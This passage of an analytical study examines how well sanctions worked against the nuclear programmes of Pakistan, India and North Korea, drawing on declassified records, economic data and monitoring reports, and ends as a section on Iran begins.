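Libya's centrifuges came from the network that had equipped Pakistan's enrichment plant. Pakistan built that plant while the United States alternately cut off and increased aid to the country. Neither Pakistan nor its larger rival, India, ever joined the NPT, so neither broke the treaty by building a bomb. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998, and Pakistan followed with six tests later that month. The 1998 sanctions hurt Pakistan badly but India very little. Both countries kept their weapons, and by the end of 2001 the United States had lifted nearly all the sanctions.

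### Pakistan's two routes to a bomb

India defeated Pakistan in the 1971 war, and Pakistan's eastern half became Bangladesh. President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto then secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. In 1973 his government began negotiating with a French company for a reprocessing plant, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents.

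American officials first tried to bargain. In April 1977 Warren Christopher, the acting Secretary of State, suggested offering Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid, reactor fuel and financing for a French power reactor if he gave up the plant. President Carter doubted several parts of the package. In July the army overthrew Bhutto, so nobody found out whether he would have accepted. The United States withheld aid because of the plant and restored the aid after France cancelled the contract in 1978.

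By then Pakistan had another way to make fissile material. A. Q. Khan had stolen centrifuge plans from a uranium enrichment company in the Netherlands, and Pakistani agents were in Europe buying parts, many of which also had ordinary industrial uses. American intelligence analysts had concentrated on plutonium and missed the enrichment programme until British customs officers noticed the purchases in 1978. Britain moved to stop sales of the electrical inverters that run centrifuges, but it acted too late, and Pakistan soon learned to make its own. This helps explain why Miller counts the sanctions of 1977–78 as a failure, even though Pakistan never got its French plant.

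The United States and Britain then asked other supplier countries to refuse Pakistan's orders. The United States sent about 300 requests over three years, according to the National Security Archive. In April 1979 it also cut off aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment, which restricts aid to countries that import enrichment technology. European governments were unwilling to apply similar pressure. The American ambassador who toured their capitals that autumn reported "little enthusiasm" for following the American position.

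The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* shows how quickly American aims shrank. By June 1979 the State Department thought it had "reached a dead end" and no longer expected to stop the enrichment plant. It hoped to persuade Pakistan not to test a bomb or pass the technology to other countries. Pakistan could accept the limit on testing without giving up much. Its foreign minister, Agha Shahi, told the Americans that the value of a nuclear capability lay in possessing it, not using it.

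### The Afghan war and the Pressler amendment

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Within weeks the American defence secretary told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in aid. General Zia-ul-Haq, who had taken power from Bhutto, called it "peanuts" and also wanted a guarantee against Indian attack. In 1981 President Reagan's administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion over six years and to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters. Congress waived the Symington Amendment to allow the aid.

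The Reagan administration argued that generous aid could also slow the bomb programme. A State Department draft paper of April 1981 said that countries sought nuclear weapons because they felt insecure, so American arms and a closer relationship might persuade Pakistan to forgo them, or at least to delay a test. The aid was meant to raise O, the sender's offer, and lower V, the value of the bomb, in the target's calculation. The United States could also threaten to withdraw the aid later, but that threat was weak while the war lasted. The department's intelligence analysts had written in March that Pakistan would not give up the programme.

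In 1982 American intelligence found Pakistani agents trying to order metal hemispheres for nuclear explosives. President Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, who conceded that the information "must be true" and then denied everything. That December George Shultz, the Secretary of State, told Reagan there was overwhelming evidence that Zia was breaking his promises, but American aid continued. In 1986 Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, warned that Zia would conclude he could "lie to us with impunity".

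In 1985 Senator John Glenn and other members of Congress proposed a stricter condition, under which aid would continue only if the president certified that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The administration won support for a weaker text, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan could therefore develop a bomb without losing aid, as long as it stopped short of having one. Reagan certified in 1986, and again in 1987 after the conviction of a man who had tried to buy supplies for the enrichment plant. Congress let the Symington waiver lapse for a time in 1987, then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six that Reagan wanted.

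In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the Pressler amendment ended aid worth more than $500 million a year. It also blocked the delivery of 28 more F-16s, for which Pakistan paid about $658 million. Bush probably would not have acted if he had still needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army, which had left Afghanistan in February 1989. Reagan had kept aid flowing during the war despite strong evidence of a weapons program. But the Soviet withdrawal does not fully explain the cutoff, because Bush still certified Pakistan later in 1989, and in 1990 Pakistan had reportedly made uranium cores for bombs.

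In Miller's terms, Pakistan depended heavily on American aid in the 1980s but had little reason to believe the United States would cut it off. By the time the United States did, Pakistan could already make a bomb, and Washington was left with little other support it could threaten to withdraw.

### Why India tested and Pakistan followed

India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful explosion. Canada ended nuclear cooperation in response, and a 1978 American law on nuclear exports put India's supply of reactor fuel in doubt. The penalties were modest for a country that wasn't an American ally and bought many of its weapons from the Soviet Union, yet India did not test again for 24 years.

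Foreign pressure may be part of the reason. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, quote Ramaswamy Venkataraman, a former defence minister and president, who said that India had finished preparing a test in 1983 but shelved it under international pressure, and that the same thing happened in 1995. He is a better witness to the earlier decision because he was defence minister in 1983 but had left office by 1995.

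By 1998 India's government thought waiting to test was becoming riskier. NPT members had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and in 1996 negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. According to The National Interest's *No Surprise*, the chance to become an accepted nuclear power seemed to be disappearing while China's economy and armed forces were growing much faster than India's. In March 1998 the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had long favoured an open nuclear arsenal, came to power. India tested on 11 and 13 May.

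The United States had about two weeks to dissuade Pakistan from testing. President Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif several times and sent Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, to Islamabad with a senior general. They offered to work for repeal of the Pressler amendment, release of the F-16s, new economic and military aid, and a visit to Washington for Sharif. But Clinton could not deliver the most valuable parts without Congress, and Pakistan had already paid for the F-16s. The package also lacked the firm guarantee against Indian attack that Zia had sought in 1980.

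Sharif's government feared that India would exploit any doubt about whether Pakistan's bombs worked. On 18 May India's home minister, L. K. Advani, warned Pakistan that India's tests had changed the situation in Kashmir, which both countries claim. The night before Pakistan's first test, its officials told other governments that they expected an air attack on the country's nuclear sites. No attack came, and the alarm was probably false. Sharif also saw the leaders of the G-8, a group of large industrial countries and Russia, condemn India at their mid-May meeting without agreeing on joint sanctions.

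At home the opposition leader, Benazir Bhutto, demanded a test, as did religious parties and much of the press. Sharif told Clinton that he might lose office if he held back. Some ministers worried about the cost, and the finance minister, Sartaj Aziz, reportedly advised against testing and warned that the economy was too weak to withstand sanctions. Sharif went ahead with the tests on 28 May.

A month earlier, American threats and a modest offer might have kept Pakistan from testing, because it could deter India without a test as long as India did not test either. India's tests made a test much more valuable to Pakistan and made going without one much riskier. The American offer did not grow nearly as much, especially given Pakistan's doubts that Congress would honour it.

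### The same sanctions on two economies

The Glenn Amendment required Clinton to sanction India and Pakistan after they tested nuclear weapons. He stopped most aid, government export credit and military sales to both countries. Fourteen other countries also suspended aid programmes, though only Japan's were large. On 12 June the G-8 foreign ministers agreed to oppose new lending to India and Pakistan by the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), except for humanitarian purposes. The United States needed other countries' support to block loans because it had less than 18 per cent of the votes in each institution, and even the seven largest Western economies together had only about 45 per cent.

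Most of the figures below come from Morrow and Carriere. India's 1998 growth rate comes from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999), and the data on trade with India come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Trade with the United States | US exports of $3.6 billion in 1997 and $3.5 billion in 1998 | The US was a minor supplier overall, but Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of its white wheat |
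| Foreign reserves in April 1998 | $26 billion, about six months of imports | $1.4 billion, about three months of imports |
| Foreign reserves that autumn | Above the April level by October | $458 million in early November |
| Main lending blocked | New World Bank project loans; $1.2 billion in Japanese loans | $1.2 billion still due from an IMF credit; a linked World Bank loan; Japanese loans, which had totalled $231 million in 1997–98 |
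| Economic growth | Roughly 4 to 5 per cent in 1997, depending on the series; 5.6 per cent in 1998 | 5.3 per cent in 1997–98; 3.1 per cent in 1998–99 |
| Credit rating | Moody's cuts it from investment grade to speculative in June | Already speculative; Standard & Poor's cuts it further over doubts about debt payments |

India received most of its foreign aid as loans for particular projects, which lenders pay out over several years. The sanctions stopped new loans but not payments on old ones, so the World Bank still paid India $539 million in the second half of 1998. Private investors were more nervous, and in the three months from April, $4.2 billion less capital flowed into India than a year earlier, a drop equal to about 1 per cent of national output. India made up the loss by selling more than $4 billion of special bonds to Indians living abroad.

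Pakistan had no such cushion. After a decade of bad economic management, it relied on the IMF for quick funding, and other lenders followed the IMF's lead. The Islamic Development Bank was arranging a $1.5 billion rescue but made it conditional on Pakistan reaching an agreement with the IMF, and by September could offer only $200 million. On the open market, the rupee fell from 45 to the dollar in early May to 63 in mid-July. Pakistan came close to default and in January 1999 had to renegotiate its debts to foreign governments. Its next finance minister, Ishaq Dar, admitted that the government had never expected the sanctions to do such serious damage.

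Sanctions did not cause all of these losses. To estimate how much they did cause, Morrow and Carriere looked at share prices on days when news about sanctions broke. Indian shares fell almost 10 per cent relative to the rest of Asia just after Washington published the details on 18 June. They rose about 12 per cent relative to the international market after the US Senate voted to exempt farm exports on 9 July. But they did not recover when Clinton eased the sanctions in November, so Morrow and Carriere attribute most of that year's fall to India's budget and its weak coalition government. Pakistan's government made its crisis worse by freezing foreign-currency accounts on the day of the first test, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home. The freeze was partly a response to the expected sanctions, so the two causes are hard to separate.

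The Trade Commission's estimates are much lower. It used a trade model to estimate that renewed American sanctions would cost India $320 million a year and Pakistan $57 million. India's government estimated its loss in 1998 at $1.5 billion, which is still under 0.4 per cent of national output. The figure for Pakistan understates the damage in 1998, which came mainly from the blocked IMF credit and the panic that followed, rather than from lost trade with the United States. The Commission also reported that Pakistan's economy grew by 5.4 per cent in 1998, which is close to Morrow and Carriere's figure for the financial year ending in June 1998. Most of that financial year came before the tests, so the 3.1 per cent growth in the next year is a better guide to the effect of the crisis.

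### How Washington's resolve weakened

The Glenn Amendment was meant to prevent exceptions like the one Reagan had made for Pakistan. Leonard Weiss, a senior aide to Glenn, said Congress gave the president no power to waive the penalties for a nuclear test because it feared Reagan would ignore a Pakistani test during the Afghan war. In 1998, however, Congress itself removed the penalties.

American farmers got the first exemption from the sanctions. Pakistan was due to buy wheat at an auction in mid-July, and American growers could not compete without government export credit. On 9 July, less than two months after India's first test, the Senate voted 98–0 to exempt farm exports for a year. American growers won the contract. According to the Trade Commission's model, withholding the credits would have made the United States as a whole about $27 million better off, because the credits worked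 like an export subsidy. But it would have hurt wheat growers in a few north-western states, whose senators pressed hard for the exemption.

The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* describes how Congress and Clinton then eased the sanctions. Glenn had threatened to delay the farm bill unless its sponsors dropped a wider waiver. Days later, while he was away training for a space shuttle flight, the Senate approved the waiver as a separate measure, the Brownback amendment. It became law in October 1998, and in November Clinton restored export credit and supported IMF help for Pakistan. He also agreed to give Pakistan $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods for the undelivered F-16s. Together with an earlier refund, this covered most of what Pakistan had paid.

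In October 1999 Congress gave the president permanent authority to waive the Glenn penalties for both countries, as well as the older Symington and Pressler penalties on Pakistan. Pakistan could now get more relief from American nuclear sanctions than before it tested. Recent events had little effect on the vote. That summer Pakistani forces had crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, and India had published a plan for nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. Pakistan's army had overthrown Sharif only a day or two before Congress passed the bill.

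American interests in the two countries differed. India was opening its economy to foreign companies, and some members of Congress saw it as a counterweight to China. The Indian-American population grew from 387,000 in 1980 to 1.2 million in 1997, and by mid-1999 more than a quarter of the House of Representatives had joined a group promoting relations with India. Pakistan had far fewer supporters in Congress, but it was so vulnerable to sanctions that the United States feared continuing them might cause its collapse. Senator Richard Lugar warned that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was not in America's interests, and officials worried that a bankrupt government might sell its nuclear technology.

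After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan. On 22 September President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan. Congress also allowed him to waive a separate ban on aid to governments that had taken power in a coup, and the United States gave Pakistan $600 million in emergency support.

India received a larger concession in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell nuclear fuel and reactors to India even though some Indian nuclear sites remained outside safeguards. Because every member had to agree, the United States ran a lobbying campaign that Highsmith calls "extensive and bruising". In return, India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test. Supporters argued that some inspection was better than none and that India would not have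 disarmed anyway. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that a country outside the NPT was getting benefits that others had received for giving up the bomb. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and was refused.

The short duration of the 1998 sanctions matters for deterrence because the harm a government expects from sanctions depends on how long it expects them to last. If a test is worth 100 units to a government and sanctions would do 5 units of harm a month, they should deter it only if it expects them to last more than 20 months. The main economic sanctions on Pakistan lasted about six months. Sharif could not have known in May 1998 that they would end so soon. The 1979 cut-off had lasted about two years, but the one that began in 1990 was still in force.

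### What the sanctions achieved

In June 1998 the United States called on India and Pakistan to stop testing, sign the CTBT, stop making fissile material for weapons, not deploy nuclear missiles, control exports of sensitive technology and reduce tension over Kashmir. It did not demand immediate disarmament, which few specialists thought possible. Brookings' *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy* dismissed complete rollback as a quixotic hope and argued that indefinite sanctions would damage other American interests.

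The best evidence of delay concerns Pakistan's supply of fissile material. American intelligence estimated in 1975 that Pakistan could have a plutonium device as early as 1978 if it had a reprocessing plant. Without the French plant, Pakistan had to rely on centrifuges, and American analysts in 1981 did not expect these to produce enough uranium for a test before 1983. The cancelled contract may therefore have delayed Pakistan by several years. American officials believed that export controls also slowed but could not stop the centrifuge programme. Aid cut-offs had no comparable effect, and the enrichment plant made much of its progress while Pakistan was receiving American aid.

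The delay in testing was much longer, but sanctions are only one possible cause. Pakistan could probably have tested by the mid-1980s but waited until 1998. Until 1990, fear of losing American aid gave it a reason to wait. It also had reason to fear that a test would provoke India to build a larger arsenal or attack Pakistan's nuclear sites, and Shahi's remark suggests that it saw little need for a test. For India, Venkataraman's account of 1983 is direct evidence that foreign pressure mattered, though it doesn't show how much of that pressure was economic.

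India announced a voluntary halt to nuclear testing in May 1998, and Pakistan did so in June. Neither has tested since, so the United States got the first item on its list. The timing is consistent with a desire to limit the sanctions, but both governments had just shown that they had working weapons, and India had said its planned series of tests was complete before Washington announced the detailed penalties. Both also continued to hold back long after the sanctions ended. Since 2008 India has had another reason not to test, because a test could end its access to the foreign fuel and reactors it is now allowed to buy.

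Talbott negotiated at length with both governments over nuclear limits. In September 1998 both indicated that they were ready to sign the CTBT, and traders in Karachi expected this to bring sanctions relief. This is fair evidence that sanctions helped produce the promises, but neither country signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, which made it much harder for American diplomats to press others to join. Both countries continued to make fissile material, and Khan's network went on selling Pakistani technology for several more years.

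The United States also gave up much of its bargaining power before it had a firm agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* set out an alternative in which the president would waive sanctions in return for specific steps, perhaps starting with Pakistan's signature on the CTBT. This might have worked best in autumn 1998, when Pakistan was desperate for IMF money. The argument against holding out for such a deal was that Pakistan might have collapsed first. Congress was in any case unwilling to hold out, according to the Arms Control Association.

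**A warning to other countries.** Talbott defended the sanctions partly as a way to discourage other countries from testing. Morrow and Carriere agree that the costs were high enough for another government to take into account, especially if it depended on foreign lenders. They wanted Congress to keep the penalties automatic. Highsmith adds that foreign investment losses lasted well beyond the sanctions. But other governments also saw the United States ease the penalties within six months and later persuade the nuclear suppliers to make an exception for India. Few could count on similar treatment. Pakistan was indispensable to the United States in two Afghan wars, and India offered American companies a market of about a billion people.

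## North Korea, which built an arsenal under the widest sanctions

North Korea, unlike India and Pakistan, once belonged to the NPT. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. By January 2026 it had probably assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*. No other state has built a nuclear arsenal under sanctions this broad. The Security Council at first banned mainly arms and goods for the weapons programmes, but by the end of 2017 it had banned most of the country's exports.

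### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted. They asked to see two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 the government gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In May 1994 it began unloading its reactor at Yongbyon, whose fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Clinton administration prepared UN sanctions and considered bombing the site. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war.

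That October the two governments reached a deal called the Agreed Framework. North Korea shut the reactor and its reprocessing plant, stopped building two much larger reactors, and let inspectors monitor the unloaded fuel. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and fewer restrictions on trade.

Miller, writing for CNAS, stresses that the deal froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years. He adds that the United States repeatedly delayed what it had promised, including sanctions relief. Builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002, a year before the first was due to be finished. By then North Korea was secretly working on enrichment with technology from A. Q. Khan's network. Miller says this violated the spirit of the deal, but did so only after the United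 States had failed to keep its side.

Koch and colleagues put more weight on unequal stakes. In their account, Kim Jong Il, who ruled from 1994 to 2011, believed his regime's survival was in question and compromised only under military threat, while the United States switched from threats to inducements once it had signed. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government would have kept a second route to the bomb in reserve whether it doubted American promises or never meant to disarm.

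In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment. They reported that North Korea had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Security Council imposed no penalty. North Korea then extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel. The United States had lost a verified freeze on plutonium in a dispute over an enrichment programme that North Korea did not show to outsiders until 2010.

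### The frozen accounts at Banco Delta Asia

North Korea struck its next bargain in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. On 19 September 2005 it agreed in principle to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the NPT. Four days earlier the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere began turning away North Korean business for fear of losing access to the American financial system.

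Haggard and Noland (2016) argue in *Hard Target* that sanctions are likely to influence a government like North Korea's only if they fall narrowly on its leaders. The Macau freeze came close to that, and it clearly hurt, because North Korea boycotted the talks over it. But North Korea also tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear device that October. The United States arranged the return of the money in June 2007, and North Korea shut Yongbyon the following month. The United States got only a temporary halt at one site from this narrow sanction, and had to lift it to get that. The talks broke down in December 2008 over how inspectors would check North Korea's account of its programme. A second nuclear test followed in May 2009.

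### From goods for the programme to coal and oil

The Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. Until 2016 they dealt mainly with arms, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods, and the companies and officials involved. The later ones targeted the ordinary economy to deprive the government of foreign currency and fuel.

| Date | What North Korea had done | Main new limits |
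|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | First nuclear test | No trade in major weapons; no sales to North Korea of goods for its nuclear and missile programmes or of luxury goods |
| March 2016 | Fourth test and a rocket launch | No coal or iron exports, except sales said to support people's livelihoods |
| November 2016 | Fifth test | Coal exports capped at 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million a year, whichever is lower |
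| August 2017 | First intercontinental missile tests | No exports of coal, iron, lead or seafood; no increase in workers abroad |
| September 2017 | Sixth test | No textile exports; refined oil imports capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels and crude oil capped at 4 million; workers abroad to return within two years |

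The US government estimated that North Korea imported about 4.5 million barrels of refined oil in 2016, so the final cap should have cut the supply by almost nine-tenths. South Korea's trade promotion agency put North Korea's exports at about $2.8 billion in 2016 and $240 million in 2018, a fall of more than 90 per cent. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4 per cent in 2018.

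North Korea had been testing bombs for a decade by the time these measures arrived, so complying would now mean giving up finished weapons. The measures did produce an offer at a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, where Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son and successor, proposed to dismantle Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift five of the resolutions passed in 2016 and 2017. President Trump said Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted. North Korea's foreign minister said Kim had asked only for relief from those that hurt civilians. The two accounts differ less than they seem, because those five resolutions contained most of the economic pressure.

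Kim's request is good evidence that the sanctions were hurting North Korea. But Yongbyon was not the country's only enrichment site, and Kim did not offer to give up his existing weapons. Accepting would have traded most of the pressure for a limit on future production. Trump refused, and the leaders left without an agreement. North Korea resumed its tests of intercontinental missiles in 2022.

### How North Korea absorbed the sanctions

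Imports fell much less than exports. In 2018 North Korea's recorded imports were about $2.6 billion, more than ten times its recorded exports. It must have paid for the difference with savings or with income that trade statistics don't include.

China accounts for more than nine-tenths of North Korea's recorded trade. It voted for every sanctions resolution, but it has never wanted to push North Korea into collapse, which could send refugees across the border and might lead to a united Korea allied to the United States. A pipeline from China supplies most of North Korea's crude oil. Cutting off that supply would probably do more damage than any other single measure, but the Security Council capped crude imports without banning them.

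Refined oil also arrives by sea. A foreign tanker meets a North Korean ship in open water and pumps the fuel across, usually after one or both have switched off the transponders that broadcast their position. False papers hide where the cargo went. *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), a report by the 11-government Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, cites UN experts as saying that North Korea has broken the refined oil cap every year since 2018. By 2024 North Korean tankers could load directly at a Russian port. They called at one terminal 43 times between March and October and took on more than a million barrels, twice the annual cap. The deliveries governments reported to the UN that year came to about 60 per cent of the cap.

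North Korea raises money by sending workers abroad and confiscating 80 to 90 per cent of what they earn, and some workers end up owing the government money. The programme brought in $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The monitoring team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, seven years after the deadline for sending them home. Most are in China, but monthly pay in Russia can be five times as high. Russia issues student visas to disguise the workers, and some of the visa holders build military drones.

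Cryptocurrency theft is newer and brings in more. It needs no cargo, no port and no bank willing to take North Korean money. Hackers pose as recruiters and send malicious software to engineers at a cryptocurrency exchange, then use the stolen access to empty its accounts. Chinese criminal groups launder the proceeds, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say*. The monitoring team found that North Korea also pays for raw materials and arms in cryptocurrency, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.

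The US State Department put the thefts of 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Adding the workers' wages gives at least $2.45 billion to $2.8 billion, roughly equal to the $2.6 billion a year in exports that North Korea had lost by 2018. The comparison is inexact because launderers take a share of stolen money, and North Korea was already sending workers abroad before 2017. On the other hand, stolen money has no production costs, unlike exported coal.

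In October 2026 thieves took $6.36 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, denied it. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) puts the sum at 22 per cent of North Korea's output in 2025. About $2.8 billion was soon out of the thieves' reach, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. But the remaining $3.6 billion exceeds North Korea's annual exports before the sanctions.

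### Who bears the cost

North Korea had survived a worse shock than sanctions before the UN imposed any. Its economy depended heavily on Soviet support and collapsed when the Soviet Union did. Haggard and Noland estimate that between 600,000 and a million people, or 3 to 5 per cent of the population, died in the famine of the 1990s. They think the government could largely have avoided the famine with minor changes in economic policy, but it was unwilling to draw on foreign sources of food. They doubt that outside powers could ever agree on sanctions nearly as severe as the famine, or that the government would necessarily respond to them.

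North Korea has been called a "hard target" because its rulers can repress the population and make it bear the losses from sanctions. The government therefore suffers much less harm (S) than the country does.

Rewards face a similar obstacle. Trade and investment would mostly benefit reformers and businesses, and the leadership has long feared their effects. Under Kim Jong Il, it described economic opening as a "Trojan horse". This lowers O, the value of the sender's offer, and may even make parts of the offer a threat. The Asian Review of Books summarises *Hard Target* as concluding that neither sanctions nor inducements worked, though inducements did slightly better.

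The economy has since recovered from the losses of 2017 and 2018. The Bank of Korea estimates that it grew by 3.1 per cent in 2023, 3.7 per cent in 2024 and 3.5 per cent in 2025, and attributes much of the latest rise to cooperation with Russia (*N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025*, The Korea Times, 2026). These figures are rough because North Korea has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. Output in 2024 was the highest since 2017 (Jones, *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*). The country had therefore lost about seven years of growth to sanctions and the closing of the border during the Covid pandemic. Income per person is about one twenty-eighth of South Korea's.

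### Russia leaves the coalition

Russia voted for all ten resolutions. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it began to run short of ammunition, which North Korea had in large quantities. In May 2022, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in September 2023 North Korean munitions began to reach Russia, in breach of the arms embargo.

One government in the monitoring team says Russian ships carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025, counting only two calibres. North Korea also supplied Russia with at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and sent more than 11,000 soldiers that autumn.

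Russia has paid partly in kind, with oil, air defence equipment and electronic warfare systems. It also supplied data on how the missiles performed in Ukraine, which helped North Korea improve their guidance. The Korea Times reports an estimate of $22 billion for North Korea's total foreign income from the war since 2022. If that is even roughly right, North Korea has earned more from the war than from hacking. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts all the thefts since 2017, including the one from Binance, at $12.8 billion.

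The UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions had begun to investigate the arms shipments. The Security Council had set up the panel in 2009 and had to renew its mandate each year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while China abstained, and the panel closed on 30 April. In its last weeks, three members went to Ukraine and reported that a missile that hit Kharkiv in January was North Korean.

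Russia could stop the monitoring with one veto because the monitoring needed a fresh vote to continue. The sanctions have no expiry date, so lifting them would need the consent of the United States, Britain and France, as lifting the sanctions on Iraq did. A coalition that wants its inspectors to keep working when its members disagree would have to give them a mandate that lasts until the members agree to end it.

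The United States, South Korea and nine other governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October to continue the work. It publishes detailed reports, but its other members are all American allies or partners. Some Council members feel that it lacks the authority of a Council-appointed body, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council could not agree on a chair for its own North Korea sanctions committee in the first seven months of 2026.

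Russia abandoned the sanctions for much the same reason that the United States overlooked Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s: each needed the other country's help in a war. Russia went further than the United States, which had mostly stopped applying its own penalties. It traded in goods that it had voted in the Security Council to ban, then shut down the UN panel that was documenting the trade. As a permanent member of the Council, it could also veto any punishment.

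### Was the problem enforcement?

Defenders of sanctions can reply that nobody has fully enforced them on North Korea. Imports have exceeded the oil cap every year, tens of thousands of North Korean workers stayed abroad after the deadline for their return, and China and Russia keep the economy supplied. On this view, the case shows the effects of partly enforced sanctions and is little evidence of whether North Korea would have given in to full enforcement.

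The best evidence for this reply comes from 2017 to 2019, when China enforced the export bans most strictly. Recorded exports collapsed, and within two years Kim offered to dismantle his best-known nuclear site. He might have offered more after several more years of such pressure.

However, North Korea endured a greater loss of trade during the pandemic than the sanctions had caused. It closed its own borders in January 2020, and by 2021 its recorded trade had fallen to about $700 million, roughly a tenth of the 2016 total. The government went more than two years without seeking a deal, and resumed long-range missile tests during that time. The comparison is imperfect, because a government that closes its own border can reopen it when it likes. Some oil also still came in, so a complete oil cut-off remains untested.

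A better-run coalition also could not have avoided poor enforcement, because China and Russia both border North Korea and each has its own reasons to want it to survive. Full enforcement would have required China to risk the collapse it most wants to prevent. The case is therefore weak evidence about what fully enforced sanctions would achieve, but good evidence about how much enforcement to expect when powerful neighbours want the target to survive. Stricter enforcement after 2019 might have persuaded North Korea to cap production, but probably not to give up its warheads, which it has never seriously offered to do since it began testing.

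### What North Korea says it learned from Iraq and Libya

In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, North Korea's foreign ministry said that agreeing to disarm through inspections had helped bring on the war instead of averting it. In March 2011, as NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces, the ministry described Libya's nuclear deal as a trick to disarm the country before invading it. In 2018 John Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea. A senior North Korean diplomat, Kim Kye Gwan, rejected the comparison, saying that North Korea had nuclear weapons while Libya had barely begun to develop them.

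Neither war can explain why North Korea wanted the bomb, because it first gave notice of leaving the NPT ten years before the invasion of Iraq and also began its secret enrichment work before the invasion. The argument is also an easy and convenient way to present a weapons programme as self-defence, so repeating it proves little about what Kim believes.

Fear of being overthrown more plausibly explains why North Korea keeps its weapons than why it built them, since Saddam and Gaddafi both lost power to American-backed force after giving up their programmes. American negotiators have to overcome that fear, whether or not it is sincere.

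North Korea has made its nuclear weapons harder to give up. It passed a law in 2022 that allows it to use them first, and wrote the policy into its constitution in 2023. When the United States and its partners called for continued enforcement of sanctions in October 2026, the foreign ministry complained that they were denying North Korea's "constitutional status" and said that sanctions would "never work", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Kim could change the constitution at any time, but he would have to explain to his officials and soldiers why the country no longer needed the weapons it had endured so much for.

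## Iran, which accepted limits and then dropped them

Iran, unlike North Korea, has stayed in the NPT. It has never tested a nuclear device, and its government denies wanting one. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions that had halved its oil exports. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then exceeded the limits one after another. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it in February 2026. Since then the sanctions have been only one part of the pressure on Iran.

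### What Iran denies and what inspectors found

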